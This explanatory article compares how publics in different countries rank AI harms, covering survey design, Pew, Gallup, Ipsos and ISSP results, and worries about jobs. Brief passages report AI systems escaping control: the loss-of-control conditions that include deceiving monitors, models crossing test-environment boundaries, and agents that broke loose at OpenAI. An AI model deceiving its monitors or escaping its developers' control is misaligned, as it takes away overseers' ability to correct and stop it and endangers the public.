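# How publics in different countries rank catastrophic and everyday AI harms

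## What it means for a public to rank AI harms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to write text, make images, sort job applications or carry out tasks on a computer. Since the 2010s, universities, polling firms and governments have asked the public which harms from AI they fear. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. More than a quarter dealt with the United States, and only about one in ten compared several countries.

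Newspapers often present such studies as a ranking, reporting, say, that people in a certain country fear job losses most and extinction least. These rankings are based on individuals' answers, which researchers add up, so their meaning depends on which harms the researchers asked about and how they asked people to evaluate them.

### Everyday and catastrophic harm

An everyday harm is one that AI already does, or could soon do, to ordinary people: lost work, false information, loss of privacy, an unfair decision about a loan. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of AI risks by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, describes several cases. Criminals have used synthetic speech to pose as technical support staff and trick people into paying fees or installing malicious software. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake (a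 realistic video made or altered with AI) spread the false news that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It is harder to show that AI caused job losses. In South Korea, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure to AI. The Bank of Korea, which did the research, could not determine AI's share of the losses because hiring was also changing for other reasons.

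A catastrophic harm is one on the scale of a society or of humanity. One example is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, name three conditions for it. The systems must have abilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving the people who monitor them. They must tend to use those abilities. And someone must deploy them with enough access to do damage. Experts disagree about whether all three conditions will ever be met. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that the abilities will never develop or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control.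 In November 2026, the World Internet Conference cited incidents in which advanced models had crossed the boundaries of test environments and affected real systems, though it still called the likelihood of catastrophe uncertain.

Mass-casualty misuse is a second case, such as an attack with a pathogen designed with AI's help. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Human extinction is often listed as a third catastrophe, but it is an outcome that loss of control or a biological attack might cause, so survey respondents who are given all three in one list have to compare causes with a result.

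There is no agreed threshold for how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic. California's legislature set one in September 2025, when it passed a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The World Internet Conference uses a much higher threshold, requiring consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and a potential threat to humanity's long-term survival. A poison-gas attack that killed sixty people could meet California's definition but would fall far short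 of the World Internet Conference's.

California's definition also requires a "single incident", which excludes gradual job losses, even if they run to millions. The World Internet Conference likewise treats employment as a slow, cumulative matter that leaves time to monitor and adjust. An everyday harm can therefore do more total damage than a disaster that meets California's threshold.

### Harms that fit neither class

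Military use and mass surveillance can cause either everyday or catastrophic harm, depending on scale. Facial recognition causes an everyday harm when it leads a shop to throw out the wrong customer, but it alters a whole society when a government runs it on every camera in the country to find its critics. Similarly, a targeting system may misidentify one vehicle, or it may help to start a war.

Official definitions of AI risk give little help here. The World Internet Conference calls military applications an important part of AI safety but leaves them out of its scope. Bengio and colleagues include no section on military use and leave privacy to other assessments. The Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions neither armies nor surveillance, but its exemption for lawful federal government activity would probably cover much of what American agencies do with AI in both fields.

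Survey designers often ask about AI harms. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the polling literature by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), describes one list that includes unemployment, electricity use and more dangerous military robots. A respondent who picks the robots may be thinking of a single faulty drone or of a world war. Anyone counting that answer as fear of catastrophe has to check the exact wording first.

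### Five ways to ask

Survey questions about AI harms take five main forms, and the choice of form can change the result. The example questions here are invented.

| Form | Example | What the answers measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall mood | Does the spread of AI make you more hopeful or more worried? | The balance of feeling about AI as a whole |
| Worry about one named harm | How worried are you that AI will take people's jobs? | The level of worry: the share of people whom that harm worries |
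| Choice from a list | Which of these five harms worries you most? | Priority, but only for the top place |
| Forced ranking | Put these five harms in order, without ties. | Priority for every harm on the list |
| Open question | What, if anything, worries you about AI? | What comes to mind without help |

Mood questions don't name specific harms, so they can't be used to rank them. They also vary a good deal. Some are about whether AI will be good for society, others about whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and others about whether it makes people hopeful or afraid. Someone may well expect AI to benefit society and still be afraid of it. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no study that had systematically compared answers to these different questions.

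A question about how worried people are about one named harm combines two judgments, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Of two people who are very worried about biological weapons, one may think an attack is likely, and the other may think it is unlikely but would be unbearable. As Dreksler and colleagues point out, such questions also tend to leave unclear whether people are answering for themselves or for society. Respondents also don't have to choose between harms, so they can say they are very worried about every one the interviewer mentions.

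When people choose from a list, voting for one harm leaves fewer votes for the others. Some surveys soften this by allowing several choices, as a British government survey did in 2023 when it let people choose up to three risks out of nine. The result measures priority, but only among the harms on the list. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, warns that the number of options, their descriptions and their order can all influence the answers. How finely the designers divide the harms also matters. Separate items for "losing my own job" and "young people finding no work" will split votes that a single item called "jobs" would have collected.

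A forced ranking yields the most information per person but also takes the most effort to answer. Pew Research Center recommends four or perhaps five answer choices in most questions because people have trouble keeping more in mind, and a ranking of a dozen harms far exceeds that. Rankings also don't record how strongly people feel, so someone terrified of every harm and someone mildly uneasy about them all can give the same ranking.

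All of these questions except the mood questions are prompted, meaning that they name the harms for the respondent. Open questions let respondents name the harms themselves. In a German study that Dreksler and colleagues describe, almost 15,000 adults could write down the AI issues that had recently concerned them most, or write that none had. Researchers sort such replies into categories to learn what is on people's minds. This is narrower than what worries them, since a person may forget to mention a harm that she would call very worrying if asked. Pew Research Center generally puts open questions near the start of a questionnaire because people tend to repeat whatever earlier questions brought up.

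### Level of worry and priority

Two of these forms can produce very different results. Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 people about each harm separately, and 800 say they worry about jobs while 700 say they worry about loss of control. The firm then asks the same people for their single greatest worry. This time 450 name jobs, 80 name loss of control, and the other 470 name something else, such as false information, or cannot decide.

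| Invented survey of 1,000 people | Jobs | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worry about this harm | 800 (80%) | 700 (70%) |
| Name it as their greatest worry | 450 (45%) | 80 (8%) |

Nearly as many respondents worry about loss of control of AI as about jobs, but more than five times as many rank jobs first. Both results can hold because the two groups largely overlap. They add up to 1,500 in a survey of 1,000, so at least 500 respondents must belong to both, and each can name only one greatest worry. Of the 700 who worry about loss of control, at least 620 do not name it as their greatest worry. A newspaper could truthfully report either that seven in ten people fear losing control of AI or that fewer than one in ten put that fear first, and its readers would form a very different idea of the same 1,000 people depending on which figure it chose.

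The 700 figure doesn't show whether people would want a government to deal with loss of control before unemployment. People outside the 80 who named loss of control as their greatest worry may still worry about it. Everyone who named jobs might rank it second, or they might all rank it last, and the count would still be 80. Only a full ranking would distinguish these two cases. Priority is probably the better guide for a government that has time to pass one law this year, and level of worry for a government that wants to know whether people see a problem at all.

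The 1,000 people can represent a country only if they are a representative sample, meaning that their mix of age, gender, education and similar traits matches the population's. If they are selected at random, a percentage from the survey will fall within about 3 points of the true figure in 95 samples out of 100 (the margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031), so a two-point gap between two countries may be due to chance.

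### Comparing countries and comparing harms

A survey of several countries can show which country worries more about a particular harm, or which harm each country ranks first. People often confuse these two comparisons. Two more invented countries show the difference.

| Level of worry (invented) | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | 80% | 50% |
| Loss of control | 70% | 55% |

Loss of control worries more people in A than in B, but it is the more common of the two worries only in B. The statement that A is "more worried about loss of control" is therefore correct, but it doesn't mean that A's public ranks this harm higher than B's does.

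The two comparisons are also open to different errors. If people in A are readier to say "worried" about anything a pollster mentions, all of A's percentages rise, and the gap between A and B partly reflects a habit of speech. The order of harms within A is more likely to stay the same, since the habit affects both figures.

Studies of many countries often report the median of the national percentages, which is the middle one when they are put in order. If the share of people who are worried in five countries is 30, 40, 55, 70 and 90 percent, the median is 55 percent. Each country counts equally, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, has no more weight than Ireland, with about five million. A median of 55 percent therefore does not mean that 55 percent of all the people in those countries are worried.

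## Surveys of overall hope and worry about AI

The largest international surveys on AI mostly ask about overall mood, and their results appear to conflict. In nearly every country Pew Research Center surveyed, more people are mainly worried about AI than mainly enthusiastic. Gallup found more positive than negative feeling in 34 of the 37 countries it surveyed in 2026. Differences in what each organisation asked, and whom it asked, explain much of the conflict.

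### Pew's 25 countries in 2025

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a Pew survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and another 5,023 adults in the United States in June. Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 high-income countries and face to face in ten others, of which only Israel is high-income. Nearly all respondents in Australia and the United States answered online.

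The interviewers first told people that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. They asked how much people had heard or read about it, and then how, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel". The three possible answers were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, and equally concerned and excited.

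Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally, and 16% were more excited than concerned. These are separate medians, so they don't add up to 100. The table gives the results for 16 of the countries.

| Pew, 2025 (% of adults) | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 |
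| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 2 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 0 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 3 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 2 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 10 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 |
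| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

More people are concerned than excited about AI in 23 of the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's survey; the exceptions are Israel and South Korea. But Pew counts 15 countries where the largest group is equally concerned and excited, so describing these publics only as worried leaves out the most common reaction.

The low figures at the bottom of the table also have different causes. South Korea has the smallest share of mainly concerned people, but so many South Koreans chose the middle answer that 77% are at least as concerned as they are excited. In India, a quarter of respondents gave no answer. Among those who answered, 26% were mainly concerned, close to Japan's figure.

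Within countries, older people, women, people with less education and people who use the internet less are more likely to be mainly concerned. These differences can be larger than those between countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over are mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In the United Kingdom, the figures are 47% for women and 32% for men. The pattern was similar in an earlier Pew Research Center survey, reported in *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*, in which men, younger adults and people with more education were often more likely to say that AI was good for society.

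### Pew's 37 countries in 2026

Pew published its next international results on 17 September 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37 countries, where Pew asked about jobs as well as overall mood. Additions since the previous survey include Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Thailand, as well as the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Most of these are middle-income countries, so rich countries dominate the results less than before. Pew again combined telephone, face-to-face and online interviews, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026).

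Press accounts give different sizes and dates for the survey. Horváth's *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026), on the Hungarian news site 444, reports more than 42,000 people interviewed from early February to mid-May. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports more than 50,000 people surveyed from February to June. Horváth's dates match those for Pew's spring interviews, 8 February to 13 May, in Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026). The June date probably comes from the American part of the survey, since Pew asked US adults the same questions in the last week of June.

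The News International reports that a median of 37% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. This doesn't show that concern rose from 34% to 37%, because the two medians come from different sets of countries, and adding countries can change a median even if nobody changes their mind.

Pew conducted its 2026 interviews in the spring. As Horváth points out, they ended before the news that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken loose at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Researchers' warnings of a danger to humanity then became much more prominent in public debate, so Pew's figures may not reflect how people felt in the autumn of 2026.

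### Gallup and Ipsos

Five days after Pew, Gallup published a survey that also covered 37 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported that optimism about AI outweighs concern, even though worry is high in Western countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that more adults expressed positive than negative feelings in 34 of the 37 countries. A majority of the adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 countries, and a majority expected it to be good for their country in 18.

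The drop from 25 countries to 18 suggests that people are more hopeful about what AI will do for them than for everyone around them. The figure of 34 isn't directly comparable because it counts countries where positive feelings lead, which is easier to achieve than a majority. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes the same split in the United States, where people like using AI but fear what it will do to the world.

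Ipsos, a market-research company based in Paris, has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), published on 2 June, covers 32 countries and compares the share of people who say AI makes them "excited" with the share who say it makes them "nervous". The two shares are now almost equal, and many people report both feelings. They can do so because Ipsos records excitement and nervousness as separate answers, so a person who would have to pick the middle answer in Pew's survey is counted in both shares.

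Across the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed, an average of 54% of people said that products and services using AI had changed their lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected a greater impact on their daily lives in the next three to five. These figures measure how important people think AI is, but not whether they like it.

| Survey | Countries | What people weighed | Overall result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
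| Pew, 2025 | 25 | Concern against excitement, with a middle answer | Concerned 34%, equally 42%, excited 16% (medians) |
| Pew, 2026 | 37 | The same | Concerned 37%, equally 41% (medians) |
| Gallup, 2026 | 37 | Positive and negative feelings; expected effects on daily life and on the country | Positive feelings lead in 34 countries |
| Ipsos, 2026 | 32 | Excitement and nervousness, each on its own | Almost equal |

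### Why Pew and Gallup seem to disagree

The middle answer probably explains the largest part of the difference. Pew's headline comparison of concerned and excited people leaves out the roughly four in ten who feel both equally. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) collects five surveys of the United States, all with random samples, and two of them hint at how people in the middle would answer if they had to take a side. When Pew asked Americans in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% took the middle answer and 9% were more excited. When Quinnipiac University made people choose in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. The negative share is almost the same in both surveys, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in the second. Most Americans in the middle therefore seem to lean positive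 when they have to choose. The comparison is rough, because expecting AI to do good isn't the same as being excited about it, and the two surveys questioned different people.

If people in the middle lean the same way elsewhere, Pew's own figures come close to Gallup's. In 2025 there were only three countries in which the concerned outnumbered the other two groups put together: the United States (50% against 48%), Italy (50% against 49%) and Brazil (48% against 47%). In the other 22, positive answers could lead without anyone changing their mind, provided that enough of the middle group leaned that way. In Germany, where 29% are mainly concerned, 53% are in the middle and 17% are mainly excited, 62% of the middle group would be enough:

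17 + 0.62 × 53 ≈ 49.9, against 29 + 0.38 × 53 ≈ 49.1.

In Greece it would take about 98% of the middle group, which is hard to believe. So the middle answer can account for the difference in countries with a large undecided group, but probably not in the most worried countries.

Wording may account for some of the rest, since "excited" is a stronger word than "concerned". Someone who finds a translation app useful but wonders a little about her privacy feels positive about AI on the whole, and is somewhat concerned but not excited. She might well be among the mainly concerned in Pew's survey, but she would more likely be among the positive in a count of positive and negative feelings.

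Pew and Gallup also differ in whose answers they counted. Gallup's result on daily life covers only adults who are aware of AI, while Pew asked everyone its question on mood. In Kenya, 49% of Pew's respondents had heard nothing at all about AI, yet only 10% gave no answer when asked how its growing use made them feel. Many of those who had heard nothing must have been reacting to the definition the interviewer had just read out. Leaving such people out would tend to make the results more positive, because in many countries the people who know most about AI are also the most enthusiastic. In South Korea, Pew found that 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But the difference in whose answers were counted can't explain much in Germany or Australia, where 4% or fewer had heard nothing.

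The fact that both surveys included 37 countries does not mean they included the same countries. A count such as "34 of 37" depends heavily on which countries are on the list. It also gives a country where positive feelings lead by one point the same weight as one where they lead by fifty.

All five surveys of Americans that Roser collected got more negative than positive answers, despite their different wordings. In one, which Gallup ran with Bentley University in May 2026, only 9% chose the positive option. Wording can therefore make a public with mixed views look hopeful or worried, but it has much less effect where most people have made up their minds.

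### Where people worry more

All three organisations report the most worry in the West. A chapter of Lippert's report covers how concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to be excited about products that use it, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. In another international survey, which GZERO Media (2026) described in June, the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive balance, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil.

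English-speaking countries stand out most clearly for their concern about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 50% of people in the United States, 49% in Australia, 45% in Canada and 39% in the United Kingdom were mainly concerned, compared with a median of 34%. Concern was also somewhat higher in richer countries. The median was 36% in the 16 countries the World Bank classes as high-income and 31% in the nine it classes as middle-income. Leaving out people who gave no answer, who are far more numerous in the middle-income countries, shrinks the gap from five points to about four. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, a British commentary on the same data, goes too far in describing richer countries as "consistently" more pessimistic.

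That difference is small compared with the differences among rich countries, which range from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy. Japan (28%), Germany (29%) and Sweden (31%) are less worried than Mexico (35%) or Argentina (39%). Southern Europe is almost as worried as the English-speaking world. South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria are at the low end of the scale. The Economics Observatory notes that these four have little in common in income, geography or politics.

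Pew's survey found about as much enthusiasm in poorer countries as in richer ones. The median share of people who were mainly excited was 16% in the middle-income countries and 15.5% in the high-income ones. The share was 20% in Nigeria and 22% in Sweden. The African and Asian middle-income countries stand out in these data because fewer people there are mainly worried and more have no opinion. The evidence for hope in those countries comes from the other surveys, which asked about benefits, products or society as a whole.

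Brazil is the most striking exception, with different results in different surveys. In Pew's 2025 survey it was among the five most worried countries, with 48% mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited. In the survey that GZERO Media described, it was among the four most hopeful. A Brazilian could give both answers, since one question was about society and the other about feelings. But Pew also interviewed people face to face and in an earlier year, so the wording may not fully explain the difference. One survey is not enough to call Brazilians either hopeful or fearful about AI.

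Gallup calls its regional finding the "Paradox of the Worried West". Gault reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Pew found that people in richer countries have heard more about AI. The correlation between national income per person and the share of adults who have heard a lot about AI was 0.81 in 2025, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Several of the countries where more people have heard a lot about AI also have some of the most worried publics. Within many countries, however, better-informed and better-connected people worry less. In Greece, 20% of those who are online almost constantly are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of everyone else.

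A country can have a high level of concern in every group and still have less of it among heavy internet users. So high concern in countries with many AI users doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it.

### Whether the gap is growing

Showing that the gap between countries is growing would require answers to the same question from the same countries over several years. Pew Research Center's longest series of this kind covers only the United States, and *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports it year by year.

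| United States (% of adults) | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the change came between 2022 and 2023. Since then, the share of Americans who are mainly concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%, and these movements are within or close to the surveys' margins of error. Pew changed the question slightly after the first year. As Roser notes, in 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a definition. This change can't explain the jump in 2023, because the 2021 and 2022 results are almost the same.

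Ipsos, using different questions in many more countries, found a shift in attitudes at the same point. It dates the shift to the arrival of ChatGPT, between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, and says attitudes haven't changed much since. That seems inconsistent with the subtitle of its 2026 release, in which the divide between wonder and worry "deepens".

Outside the United States, Pew found concern growing "in some places" between its two international surveys. Horváth reports that Hungary is one of them, and that in many countries the increase is among young people, who had been the least worried group. Concern in Hungary was at 33% in 2025, well below the American figure. If concern is rising in countries like Hungary while staying flat in the United States, the gap is narrowing. Two surveys a year apart are too few to establish that, but they don't support the idea that Western and non-Western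 publics are steadily moving apart.

### What a mood question leaves out

None of these results shows which harms people have in mind. In Pew's 2026 survey, according to Horváth, 76% of both Australians and South Koreans expected AI to leave fewer jobs. A year earlier, 49% of Australians but only 16% of South Koreans had been mainly concerned about AI. The two publics thus shared an expectation about one everyday harm but were at opposite ends of the scale of overall concern. Australians may also fear other harms or mind job losses more, or South Koreans may expect larger benefits in return. To find out, pollsters would have to ask about specific harms by name.

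## Surveys of everyday harms: jobs, inequality, privacy and false information

Researchers have better international data on jobs than on any other everyday harm. In many of the countries surveyed, more than half of people fear or expect that AI will take away jobs. The broadest evidence on privacy, false information and loss of human contact comes from a single study of 47 countries. There is less data on inequality.

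### Worry about jobs in 29 countries

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a long-running collaboration of research institutes that put the same questions to people in many countries. Its 2024 questions, on digital life, included one about how worried people were that within ten years machines, computer programmes and AI "will take over many of the jobs done by humans". Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, report the answers of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. They counted as worried anyone who chose "very worried" or "somewhat worried" from the five possible answers.

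On average, with each country counting equally, about 60% of people were worried. The figure was about 43% in Finland, 68% in the United States and 82% in the Philippines. Lithuania was also near the low end and Greece near the high end. Many other countries were close to the average, and Bautista and colleagues warn against ranking them on small differences. With around 1,400 respondents per country, the margin of error for each is almost three points.

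The question covers more than AI, since someone worried about factory robots or supermarket self-checkouts could also answer yes. Interview dates also varied across countries, from late 2022 to early 2026. Ipsos found a shift in attitudes to AI between 2022 and 2023, so early interviews may understate how worried people in a country are now.

Filipinos were also the most uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car and with having a robot operate on them, so their unease goes beyond work. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, calls Southeast Asian countries "consistently the most optimistic". But its evidence comes largely from Ipsos's 2025 survey, which included Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore but not the Philippines. The ISSP results include the Philippines and none of those four, so both sets of results can be right,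 but four countries are too few to describe the whole region.

### What people expect, by income and age

Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries measured what people expect to happen to jobs over the next 20 years, not how worried they are. More people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that this expectation was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. The United States was the third most pessimistic country, at 71%, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The two countries ahead of it must be Australia and South Korea, both at 76%.

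South Koreans gave a very different answer in a survey by Ipsos and Google. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of them expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, as did more than 60% in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and India. If the same South Koreans had answered both surveys, at least 36% of them must have expected both a net gain in jobs and fewer jobs. The wording or the choice of respondents must therefore have made a large difference. The two surveys nearly agree for Americans, 67% of whom expected AI to eliminate jobs in the Ipsos and Google survey. The South Korean result needs confirmation, because the chart accompanying these figures in the AI Index shows answers to a different question.

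Older people tend to be more concerned about AI overall, but The News International reports that in countries including Canada, France, Sweden, India, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia, people aged 18 to 34 were more likely to fear for jobs. The last three are in Southeast Asia and have a reputation for optimism.

In the United States, fear of job losses from AI has grown quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults who expected fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while the share who expected more jobs stayed at 5%. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. This group had been less pessimistic than people in middle age, but Pew now finds them just as likely as those aged 30 to 64 to expect losses. Stan (2026), in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*, reports that the European Commission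 has found a similar fear among younger workers.

### One's own job and other people's

Many more people in Western countries fear for jobs in general than for their own. The polling company YouGov asked about both in August 2025 in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States.

| YouGov, nine Western countries, 2025 | Lowest country | Highest country |
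| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates | 45% | 66% |
| Worry about AI's effect on their future career | 21% | 36% |
| Worry about AI's effect on their current job | 16% | 27% |
| Aged 18 to 29: worry about their future career | 23% | 49% |
| Aged 18 to 29: worry about their current job | 18% | 31% |

Even in the most worried country, only about a quarter of workers were worried about their current job, and no more than 9% in any country were very worried. Workers could give these answers and still be pessimistic about the job market. If 1,000 workers at equal risk expect AI to eliminate 200 of their jobs, each would expect a one-in-five chance of losing their own, and many may reasonably decide not to worry. They may also expect the losses to come after they have changed jobs or retired.

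YouGov found that 33% to 36% of people in the English-speaking countries it surveyed were worried about future careers, compared with 21% to 28% in the other five countries. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the worried outnumbered the unworried by ten points. Worry about current jobs did not divide the two groups of countries in this way.

In the spring of 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries how likely AI was to replace their current job within five years. Stanford HAI reports that 11% thought it very likely, about a quarter somewhat likely and 56% not likely. The results had hardly changed since 2024. People in North America and Europe were more hopeful that AI would improve their own job than that it would improve the job market.

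An older survey, *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that people outside the West are much more likely to fear for their own jobs. It asked more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries whether a computer or machine would replace their jobs within ten years. *Will AI Replace Jobs?*, a page by the Italian co-working business Nana Bianca, reproduces the results.

| A machine will replace my job within ten years | Definitely | Probably | Total |
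| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 36% | 39% | 75% |
| Pakistan | 31% | 41% | 72% |
| Kenya | 20% | 46% | 66% |
| Mexico | 21% | 44% | 65% |
| Chile | 20% | 44% | 64% |
| South Africa | 23% | 38% | 61% |
| United States | 18% | 30% | 48% |

AIGazine, which reproduces other parts of the same data, gives much lower figures for several rich countries. In Japan, 5% of people said AI would definitely replace their job, as did 7% in France, 8% in the United Kingdom and 10% in Germany and Australia.

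If these figures still hold, countries rank in almost opposite orders on the two questions. People in rich countries are more likely to expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs, while people in India, Pakistan and Kenya are more likely to expect to lose their own. Australians, for example, are among the most pessimistic about jobs in general in Pew's survey, but among the least likely to be certain of losing their own. However, the surveys are years apart, and people can expect a machine to take over their work without worrying about it. Pew's results alone don't show that the fear of job losses is mainly found in rich countries.

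### Latin America from 2017 to 2023

Latinobarómetro, a regular poll in Latin America, began asking about automation years before ChatGPT. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, analysed the answers of 48,403 people in 16 countries over four rounds of the poll. Overall, 45.6% agreed and another 17.5% strongly agreed with statements that machines would take jobs, though the statements changed from round to round.

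| Year | What people agreed or disagreed with | Notable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | AI and robots will destroy more jobs than they create | 28% strongly agreed, the most in any year |
| 2018 | Robots will take my job or a family member's | 69.3% agreed and 14.3% strongly agreed |
| 2020 | Robots will take my job within ten years | More than 12% strongly disagreed |
| 2023 | Robots will take my job in ten years' time | More than 12% strongly disagreed |

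Fear appears to have peaked in 2018, when almost 84% agreed or strongly agreed. Cremaschi and colleagues attribute this partly to media attention and partly to the wording, since people can more easily imagine a robot replacing someone in their family than replacing themselves. No one strongly disagreed that year, which is hard to believe of thousands of people in 16 countries. The pollsters may have offered different answer options or recorded the answers differently.

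The change from 2020 to 2023 is more reliable because the wording was almost the same in both years. Fear rose modestly in most of the countries over that period but stayed below its 2018 peak. Brazil was an exception, with unusually many people at both extremes in every round, which may partly explain why surveys of Brazilians' overall mood give such different results. From 2018 on, the statements mention only robots, so the surveys may have missed people who feared that software would take over office work.

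To find out who was most afraid, Cremaschi and colleagues used a statistical model called ordinal logistic regression, which suits answers that have an order but no fixed distance between them. With the four answers numbered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), the model is

log [ P(answer ≤ k) / P(answer > k) ] = θₖ − xβ, for k = 1, 2, 3.

Here x stands for a person's traits, such as age or education, β for the weight of each trait, and θₖ for the dividing line between one answer and the next. A positive weight makes more fearful answers more likely. For instance, a weight of 0.5 for belonging to a group multiplies the odds of a more fearful answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The researchers fitted the model separately for each country and year, adding traits one at a time as long as this improved predictions for people whose answers they had held back.

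Education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors of fear. People with less education were more afraid. In the earlier rounds, people on the left were more afraid than people on the right, but this pattern later weakened and in some cases reversed.

### Africa, South Asia and the Arab countries

Neither Afrobarometer, which polls in most African countries, nor Arab Barometer, its counterpart for the Middle East and North Africa, seems to have published results on particular AI harms. Afrobarometer does measure concern about unemployment. *What Africans Want* (Lekalake, Ntodwa and Azaglo, 2026) reports that in 38 countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025, an average of 33% of respondents named unemployment among the three most important problems for their government to address, second only to health at 38%. Unemployment mattered more to young adults and people in cities.

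These figures don't measure fear of AI, because a person may care a great deal about unemployment and expect AI to reduce it. Some evidence suggests that many young Africans and South Asians do. allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026) describes a survey in ten countries in Africa and South Asia, where young people seemed generally more optimistic than young Westerners about what AI could do for their work prospects. This is compatible with Pew's finding that young Indians fear for jobs more than older Indians do, since young Indians may still be more hopeful than young Americans.

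Otherwise, the evidence for these regions comes from the few countries that global surveys include. The ISSP results cover India and South Africa but no Arab country. The 47-country study covers Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, along with Nigeria, South Africa and India.

### Inequality

Pew also asked in its 2026 survey about AI's effect on economic inequality. Lippert reports that the public was pessimistic about this, as it was about jobs. The News International reports that people in richer countries were generally more worried than people in middle-income countries that AI would widen inequality.

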